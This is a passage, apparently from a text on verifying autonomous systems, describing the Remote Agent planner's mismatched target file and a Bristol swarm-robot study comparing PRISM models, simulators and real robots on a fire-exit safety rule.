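The Remote Agent's planner had to search much longer for its first plan in flight than an identical copy had on the ground the day before, under conditions that were supposed to be the same. Bernard and colleagues eventually found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground. The planner was working properly, but it had been tested on a slightly different problem.

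Abeywickrama and colleagues in Bristol make such comparisons deliberately. In the cloakroom study mentioned earlier, they examined the same task in a formal model, a simple simulator, a detailed simulator and a laboratory. Five robots search an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers (platforms that hold people's belongings) and take them to a strip along one wall. No robot may enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the buffer around it. The team also required that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds, which means that none of the five may do so.

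For the PRISM models, the team used the averaged simulator runs described earlier, each 200 simulated seconds long, and sorted the probabilities into five levels. They also used external cameras to record each robot's position in five trials with real robots.

All the methods showed that the robots break the fire-exit rule, as expected, because the robots wander at random and nothing in their program makes them avoid the exit. The forbidden zone covers about 11 per cent of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly at random, at least one would be inside it 46 per cent of the time, or about 91 seconds out of 200.

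The methods disagreed about how serious the problem is:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot is in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot is in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

In the PRISM model based on the simple simulator, a robot was in the forbidden zone in only 14 of 200 time steps. That simulator removes each carrier after delivery and assumes that robots always recognise objects correctly. The detailed simulator leaves the carriers in place and models friction and sensor noise. It also runs the same code as the real robots, so the remaining differences between its results and those from the laboratory must come from the physical model, the measurements or chance.

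With only five real trials and ten runs of the detailed simulator, chance could well explain the results. The cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds, and in the worst trial position data were available only 79 per cent of the time. The simulated figures may have been counted inconsistently. Under the team's rule, a robot in the forbidden zone also counts as being in the buffer, so the buffer should be occupied for at least as long as the forbidden zone. But in the detailed simulator, the buffer was occupied for 42 seconds (31 + 11) and the forbidden zone for 46.

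The formal model is also not a fully independent check. For the detailed simulator, PRISM found a robot in the forbidden zone in 46 of 200 steps, and the simulator's own average was 46 seconds. In this case, PRISM mostly reproduced the data used to build the model, so its agreement with the simulator adds little confidence, and the real robots provided a much better test.

The comparison still led to practical improvements. Verification engineers noticed that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. PRISM also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, which could leave them blocking one another indefinitely. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the fire exit and changing the robots' design to keep them away from it.

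The size of the disagreement would matter if the rule allowed some time near the exit. With a limit of 60 seconds per trial, the detailed simulator's average result would pass and the real robots' average would fail. A spacecraft team can't run five trials in the asteroid belt to check its models, but it can compare them with smaller missions closer to Earth. Starling's complete GPS records allow such a comparison for DSA's choices.
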